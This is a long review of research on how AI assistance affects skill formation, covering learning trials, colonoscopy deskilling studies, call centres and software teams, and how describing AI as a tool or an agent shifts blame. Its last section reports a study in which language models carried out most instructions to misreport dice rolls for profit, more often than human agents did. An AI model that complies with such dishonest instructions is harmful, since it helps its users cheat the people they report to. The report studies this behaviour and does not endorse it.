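Practice scores were a poor guide to learning. Pupils with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with no AI, but no better in the exam.

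The most natural explanation for the lower exam scores is that pupils learned less, because the exam covered what they had just been practising. The experiment compared groups, so it doesn't show that any pupil knew less mathematics than before, and it can't rule out that some tried less hard.

The tutor may have prevented the loss partly because it had better information, not just because it gave hints. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. An ordinary chatbot today would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but it would still give pupils the answer if they asked for it.

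### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin ran the Anthropic trial described at the start of this report (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. All the engineers knew a quiz would follow.

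The engineers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

The engineers with AI most likely scored lower because they learned less during the task, although they may also have taken the quiz less seriously. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. The engineers who let the AI write the code learned less about how to check it, which is a problem if people are expected to move from writing code to checking it.

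Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes how the engineers used the assistant. Twelve engineers averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Four had the AI write everything, four started with a question or two and ended up handing over all the coding, and four kept asking it to fix or check their code. Another 12 averaged at least 65 per cent, about as well as the engineers who worked without AI. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, three asked for explanations along with the code, and two had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it.

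The last two worked in nearly the same way as the four who had the AI write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions. But two people are too few to show whether the questions helped. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. To find out whether the questions help, researchers would have to tell some people to ask them and others not to.

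### Do people give up sooner?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some had a GPT-5 chatbot beside the practice problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the solution. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

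| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so the group with AI may have kept more people who couldn't do fractions.

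Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions before the practice. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples that disappeared at the same point as the chatbot, in case losing something from the screen had put people off. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant. The reading experiment did find more skipping, which gives the claim about persistence some support, but the evidence is less consistent than the paper's title suggests.

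Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in scores. In the second experiment, for example, the AI group's skip rate was 3 percentage points higher. If they had solved all of those extra skipped problems, they would still have been 3 points behind. But people can also give up by typing in a guess, which the skip rate doesn't count.

The effect in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. People who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than people who never had it. Ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably good at fractions already, and the short, easy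 test at the start failed to pick this up. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, so their higher score is not strong evidence that asking for hints helps.

The people who asked for answers also did 11 points worse on the final problems than on the first test. The final problems were different ones, so the drop isn't clear evidence of skill loss. A temporary change in habits or expectations is more plausible, since people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people feel that working alone takes longer than it should.

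### Puzzles with hints for sale

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, made it easier to separate the explanations by testing people before and after practice and paying them for correct answers. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 and then worked alone again. During practice, some could buy help from what looked like an AI. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, at a low price for one group and a higher price for another.

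Almost everyone improved, so there was no sign of skill loss. In the final test, people who had been able to buy help were as accurate as those who hadn't. The group with cheap help was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those with no help and 87 for those with expensive help. People with cheap help improved less than people with none in the number of objects they placed correctly per minute, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

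Wu and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between people who asked for help, who placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final test, and people who never asked, who placed 3.86. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard probably had more reason to ask. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did.

To allow for this, the researchers used a statistical model that adjusted for people's initial skill and predicted improvement from the share of time they spent on each puzzle before asking for help. An extra minute alone during practice was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final test. The number of requests for help made no difference. This fits the idea that asking for help does little harm if people think first, but the link was only just statistically significant, and people who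 persevere may learn more for other reasons.

### When AI helped people learn

AI tools have also improved what people can do unaided. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics students had one lesson from an AI tutor and another in class. Both the tutor and the class made students work through problems actively. Students spent less time with the tutor but learned more, according to tests they took straight after each lesson.

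Ordinary chatbots can help too. In a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Students who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to put an average student ahead of about 61 per cent of the group without AI. They were still ahead a week later. The gains at one week were larger for students who had used the AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them, though the students chose how to use it.

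A chatbot may have helped these undergraduates because they lacked information it could supply, and harmed Bastani's pupils because they needed practice, which it could only take away. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit every result. In a trial by Fan and colleagues, 117 students wrote essays with different kinds of support. ChatGPT improved the essays, but the students who used it didn't learn significantly more or less than the others.

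The average result across trials is positive but very uncertain. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students in total. Students with the aids gained 0.53 standard deviations more knowledge on average. But the trials differed so much that the next one could plausibly show anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88).

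Guided tutors are the most promising remedy, because they remove the easiest way to avoid practising. But pupils can get around them by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window. Many products now offer a learning mode, but users have to choose it, and people disliked the most effective designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues expect such measures to be only "band-aids". That may be too pessimistic for schools, where a teacher can decide which tool pupils use and set exams without one.

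### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people almost immediately:

| Study | Time spent with the tool | Wait before the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | As long as people liked | None |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three 20-minute essays | Until the fourth session, within the four months |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice in a class session | Until later in the same session |
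| Shen and Tamkin | About 35 minutes | A few minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 20 minutes | A short break |
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | One task | None, then a week |

None of the drops in this table is evidence of lasting deskilling. A person who does worse at fractions straight after losing a chatbot may recover within hours. The participants were also mostly students or people learning something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI, by contrast, cover mostly skilled workers but don't show what those workers are learning.

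One experiment did follow trained professionals for months. Riva and colleagues describe a working paper by Autor and colleagues on 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, some of whom got an AI drafting assistant. The AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. After three months, all the lawyers marked corrections on a document, a different task, without the AI. Senior lawyers who had used the AI did better than those who hadn't, while junior lawyers who had used it did neither better nor worse on average than those who hadn't.

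The AI did no visible harm to the skill this trial tested, and the senior lawyers seem to have learned from it. The juniors produced better drafts with the AI, but their later work without it was no better. A firm that judged them by their drafts would have overestimated their progress, as would a teacher who judged Bastani's pupils by their practice scores. The trial provides weaker evidence on whether lawyers who let an AI draft for them get worse at drafting, because the final task was a different one.

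The longest studies followed pupils for years but did not assign them to use AI. Trattner describes one that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework marks rose, but their marks in closed-book exams fell and they later did worse in entrance exams. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, pupils spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and did worse on them in later supervised tests. These results suggest the harm to learning can last when AI replaces study. But pupils who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, and other things changed in schools during those years.

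None of the studies, including those of lane-keeping assistance and colonoscopy, tested whether performance recovered. Liu and colleagues could easily have done so by giving people 20 more fraction problems without the chatbot. If the two groups soon performed equally well, the drop was probably a temporary change in effort or a gap that a little practice could close. If they didn't, there would be more reason to worry about people who use these tools every day.

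## Studies of AI in hospitals, call centres and software teams

Some people have used AI at work for months and then had to work without it, if only for a day or an hour. The Polish endoscopists are the best-known example. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that using AI makes doctors worse without it in only one study, the one on these endoscopists.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

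In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws it. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

The AI in this study marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still has to steer the camera, expose every fold of the bowel, judge what each mark is and remove any growths. Because the AI only helps with noticing, the study is weak evidence about chatbots that write whole contracts. But if doctors lose skill when a tool does so little of the job, a tool that does all of it might cause a greater loss.

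*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics in a trial of AI software for colonoscopy. The clinics introduced the software in late 2021, and from then on it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

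The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

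Quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the findings of Budzyń and colleagues the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have kept the skill but made less effort to use it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raises this possibility in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, because three months seems a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill.

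The size of the drop also varied a great deal between clinics:

| Clinic | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest. Those clinics may have had more skill to lose, but a clinic that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without new equipment. The comparison between doctors is ambiguous for the same reason. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, but the difference between these falls could easily be chance.

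### Were the later patients different?

The most serious objection is that the doctors were examining different people before and after the AI was introduced. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the proportion of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent. Men have more adenomas, so the higher proportion of men should have raised the detection rate, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. But younger people have fewer adenomas, and age matters more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones.

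The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided patients only into those under 60 and those over, so a group of 45-year-olds and a group of 59-year-olds would count as the same age. The records didn't give a reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of the difference between the patients probably remains in the results. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all of the later patients to an examination without AI.

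Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, which could have changed the mix of patients in the study. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Osmani suggests the doctors may have been tired or rushed. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones must have replaced screening, so we can't tell how much busier the doctors were.

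The results for examinations with AI are also odd. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these, compared with 22.4 per cent without AI in the same period and 28.4 per cent before they had AI. Yet in randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points on average. Perhaps the doctors had come to put in less effort even when the AI was on. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case at least part of the drop was not due to a loss of skill.

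Zhou also criticises the lack of data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors find less when they hurry. If these doctors had started hurrying because they were used to AI, AI would still be the cause, but they would need to slow down rather than retrain.

### The outcomes that didn't fall significantly

Another objection, from Margondai and colleagues, is that the study's secondary outcomes did not get significantly worse, which they call difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the main detection rate fell by a similar amount, about 21 per cent. The fall in the average number is not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number of adenomas varies so much from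 patient to patient.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. This is more reassuring, since these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer and the growths doctors most need to find. But they are rare, and the uncertainty range here also includes a 20 per cent fall. The doctors also found six cancers before and eight after, far too few to draw any conclusion.

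### The authors' reply

The journal published several letters about the study, along with a reply. In one letter, also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths practise spotting less and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. There is no evidence in the Polish data, however, that the doctors got better at something else. The letter also recommends that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular sessions with it off, which is sensible whichever explanation is right.

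Another letter raises the concern that doctors will look for the software's marks instead of looking for growths. Troya and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment where endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the picture when AI was on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed good clinical trials to find out whether the effect was real. They did not discuss the differences between the patients or the missing withdrawal times. They repeated an argument from their paper about the many trials that have compared doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, those trials exaggerate how much AI helps.

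### Norway and Japan

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those from the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on.

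| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors were about as good at finding polyps after losing the AI as before they had it. Their odds of finding one were 7 per cent lower, but the true figure could be anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, so a modest loss of skill is possible. It's also possible that the AI never helped them. If they ignored it, they may not have come to depend on it.

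The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI, so their results are a better test of dependence. They didn't get worse when it was removed. However, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and doctors at that stage of their careers normally improve with practice, which could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for the mark to appear might persist between AI days but disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. None of the earlier experiments tested for this recovery, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by following the same doctors through both arrangements.

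Doctors in the Japanese study alternated between working with and without AI, as in Poland, but their detection without it did not decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. As the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes, some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. The doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

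Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in those with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. The Japanese researchers replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers were about 2 cm across on average, too big for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way nobody measured. This is plausible, but it also counts against their own study, because if the matching failed for cancers, it may have failed for adenomas too.

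Even if the Polish result is entirely genuine, AI could still do more good than harm. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a much larger study of 334,000 colonoscopies at American hospitals for veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that received AI and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. If AI raises detection by 4.2 points when it is on, as it did there, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland, a hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in at least 59 per cent of examinations.

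That calculation treats all adenomas as equally important, but many of the extra growths that AI detects are very small. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### When the call centre's AI goes down

Customer-support agents seem to have kept some of what they learned from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered questions by text chat. Their company gradually introduced an assistant that followed the conversation and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

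When the assistant occasionally stopped working, agents who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was greater for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

An outage can show whether agents have gained or lost skill while using an AI assistant. Suppose an agent needed 40 minutes per chat before she had the assistant and needs 34 with it. If she takes 40 minutes during an outage, the improvement came entirely from the assistant. If she takes 44, she has lost skill. If she takes 37, she has kept half of the improvement. She would probably have got faster with practice anyway, so we also need to know how much agents without the assistant improved over the same months.

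An outage is useful to researchers because nobody chose it, so it can affect strong and weak agents alike, during real work and without time to prepare. It also comes after agents have used the tool for weeks or months, whereas Liu and colleagues took the chatbot away after ten minutes.

But outages aren't entirely random. Software tends to fail when it is busy, and a busy day may bring different problems or make agents hurry. Agents will look slower than they are if the fault also affects the company's other systems, and faster if they leave difficult customers until the assistant is back. Outages are also rare and short, so there isn't much data, and an agent may simply remember a suggestion from an hour earlier. The agents who followed the suggestions most closely may already have been keener to learn.

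Speed is also only part of the skill. A call-centre agent who has sent the same good answer fifty times can type it from memory without understanding why it works. She has learned something useful for a common problem, but it may not help her with a customer whose problem is new.

Agents may learn from their AI, while endoscopists apparently don't. One likely reason is that the assistant shows an agent what a good reply looks like, and the customer's response soon shows whether it worked. A mark on a screen shows a doctor where to look this time, but not how to search. The agents who gained most were also beginners, who had plenty to learn. Beginners don't always gain most, though. Among the patent lawyers in the trial by Autor and colleagues, the seniors did better afterwards.

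### Twice as much code

Software teams record who changed what, so their output is easy to count. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers and found that their output rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that a team accepts) and the revert rate (the share of accepted changes that the team later undoes) stayed flat.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the code is good. One might expect reviewers to reject more code if developers were submitting bad work, and the team to revert more of it later if the reviewers were careless. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem with it.

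Suppose that 4 of every 100 accepted changes contain a serious defect, and the team notices half of them and reverts those changes. The revert rate is 2 per cent. Now suppose that 8 in every 100 are defective, but people have so much more code to look after that they notice only a quarter. The revert rate is still 2 per cent. At the old level of output, 2 defects remained in the product for every 100 changes. With 2.09 times the output, between 12 and 13 remain in the same period. (Apart from the 2.09, these figures are invented.)

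A team might have other reasons not to revert a bad change. It often makes more sense to fix the mistake with a new change, especially if other code already depends on the original. Recent code has also had less time to fail. Some defects, such as the open registration route in Tastemaker, cause no trouble until somebody exploits them. Lawyers who file fabricated citations can expect opposing counsel to look them up, but most code isn't examined by an opponent until somebody attacks it.

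A steady merge rate doesn't show that review is sound. If reviewers have the same hours for twice as many changes, they have half as long for each one. They might accept the usual share because the code is as good as ever, or because they have stopped reading it closely. A team could test this by planting known defects in some of the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as TWI makes flawed welds to test inspectors. It could also have a security engineer check a random sample of accepted changes.

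None of this shows whether review has got worse. Rates would stay flat if developers had doubled their output and kept up their standards, but flat rates are also consistent with a serious decline.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether more coding leads to more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the highest figure, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as it did without AI.

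Some of the extra activity may have gone into larger releases, and some into experiments that people threw away. Or writing code may never have been what held teams up, and they may still spend as long as before on deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. That would be mildly reassuring, because people would still be checking. But the figures don't distinguish between a team that holds code back because it checks carefully and one that produces a lot of code nobody needs. Downloads are even harder to interpret, since they depend on what customers want.

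These studies also don't show what developers can do without AI. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that years of relying on it might make reviewers worse at finding errors, a skill that becomes more important when output doubles. Nobody has yet followed a software team long enough to find out whether this happens.

### What workers say about their own skills

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, but they record what people believe about themselves, and those beliefs can be as unreliable as the pilots' memories of the engine fire.

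Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Margondai and colleagues report that people who had more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. This could be complacency, or it could be good judgment if people trusted the AI most on easy tasks where it rarely goes wrong. The survey results don't show which, because the study included no independent check of whether the work was right.

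Scientific American reports a 2026 survey in which 70 per cent of American nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The magazine doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. People can worry about a loss that hasn't happened, particularly when it is widely covered in the news. They can also lose a skill without noticing, although some of the recruiters interviewed about their control over hiring did seem to notice.

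The veterans' hospitals surveyed doctors who had used the colonoscopy software. Of 124 endoscopists, nearly 78 per cent liked it, half thought it raised too many false alarms and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News. A quarter is much less than the 77 per cent in the national survey, perhaps because these doctors were judging one tool they knew, which marks spots on a screen, while the physicians in that survey were thinking about AI in general. The endoscopists may also be worrying too little about the risk. Their hospitals could check by switching the software off for a few weeks and comparing each doctor's detection rate with their rate before they started using it.

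## How calling AI a tool or an agent shifts blame and effort

When a doctor misses a growth that her software failed to mark, people may blame her, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. Calling the software a tool suggests that she used it badly, while calling it an agent suggests that the software itself made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about which description is right, and psychologists have studied how the choice affects people who hear it.

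### Scapegoats, gaps and crumple zones

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make convenient scapegoats. If a bank clerk says that the computer made a mistake, the customer may stop asking who programmed it or who decided to rely on it. Nissenbaum saw other obstacles to accountability: many people work on large programs, programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for the harm those products cause. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She thought there were usually people who should answer for such accidents, and that clear software standards and stricter liability would make it easier to hold them accountable.

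Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for harm a machine does. In his view, we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns while it is in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it, and neither meets the conditions for blame if it does harm. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". A chatbot doesn't necessarily learn from its users as they talk to it, but nobody wrote its rules by hand or can predict its answer to every request, so the argument applies to it fairly well.

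The main reply is that people are responsible for choosing to build and use machines they can't fully predict. Someone who lets a large dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but knows it might bite one. Similarly, a company that sells a coding assistant can't say which customer's app will end up with an open registration route, but it can expect that some will. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens up depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, and that the technology doesn't make one inevitable.

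This reply leaves some cases unresolved. If the company tested its product thoroughly and warned its customers, and something still went wrong, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a well-maintained brake fails, and insurance can compensate the victim without anyone being at fault. Matthias is probably right that blame is sometimes out of place, but it is less clear that learning machines create a new kind of problem.

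In her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued for treating machines as tools. She reasoned that people are responsible for robots because they design, make, own and operate them, and that talking about a robot as if it were a person lets those people avoid responsibility. Her argument holds makers and owners responsible as well as users.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, where the pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them out of practice at flying by hand. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein,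 Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example, in which a passenger shouts at the employee beside the check-in kiosk because the airline has cancelled her flight.

Matthias feared that nobody would take the blame, while Elish feared that the wrong person would. Both can happen in the same accident, because people who want somebody to blame but can't find anyone who clearly deserves it may blame whoever was nearest.

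### Who gets the credit for a portrait?

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its initial estimate. Christie's told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it, although a Paris art collective called Obvious had chosen the image, printed it and put it up for sale. Obvious kept all of the money, but it seems to have produced the portrait with lightly modified code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who had put his work online.

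Epstein and colleagues used a similar story to test whether the description of the AI affects who gets the credit. It featured an artist who trained the algorithm, a technologist who wrote it, a curator who chose the final picture and took it to auction, and a crowd whose pictures the algorithm learned from. Some participants read that the artist used the AI as a tool, while others read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 of proceeds or fines among the humans.

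| Party | Responsibility when the AI was an agent instead of a tool | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | More | Not eligible |
| Artist | Less | Less |
| Technologist | More | More |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

Agent language moved responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it, rather than reducing it for every human involved. The shift was about the same for the sale and the fine, so it applied to both credit and blame. Whether the AI was described as a tool or an agent, people held the artist most responsible of the humans, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

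In an earlier experiment, the researchers described the AI to everyone in the same way and asked how human-like it seemed. People who thought it more human-like gave it more responsibility, with an average rating of 4.75 compared with 3.03 for the others. They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist. People can therefore hold the AI more responsible without holding anyone else less responsible.

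The participants knew about the technologist from the story. But newspaper readers in 2018 mostly read about an algorithm that had painted a picture, and Barrat got no money and little attention. Calling AI an agent may bring developers credit or blame only when people have heard of them.

Compared with the tool version, the agent version had the AI make more of its own decisions and described it in more human-like language. Epstein and colleagues say they can't tell which difference mattered. The participants were also online workers judging somebody else's project, so the results don't show how responsible the artist herself would have felt.

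There is some evidence that using a machine can make people seem less responsible for the results. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gill in which people found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to, because they held the car responsible. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research in which AI advice diffused users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. Designers have long worried about this. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* uses the term "moral buffer" for a computer interface that distances people from the consequences of their decisions.

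### Lying about dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave when they hand over a task themselves. They gave 597 people a chance to cheat. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and was paid one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain 25 cents by lying.

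The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll herself | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
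| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly avoid knowing that she is cheating, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at similar rates. But about half of the participants chose to delegate under each method, so the vaguer methods didn't attract more people.

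The 15 per cent figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Somebody who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for somebody who picked one of the three sets of examples at random. Most people presumably didn't choose at random, and changing the labels on the dial made little difference. But some who chose a middle setting may have considered it a reasonable compromise.

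It also made little difference whether people were instructing a machine or a person. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. When the researchers replaced the dice with a tax on earnings, paid to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. Having to spell out the lie seems to deter people much more than having a person read it.

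People have long used human agents in the same way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money with a stranger tended to pick agents who would give the least. But delegation can also make people behave better. In the paper's own experiment, where group members had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation.

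Human and machine agents differed most clearly in how they handled dishonest instructions. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying, while four language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions, which is hard to do for every task in advance. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. Still, an employer who gives an assistant a vague and improper order runs some risk that the assistant will object, and a compliant machine lowers that risk.

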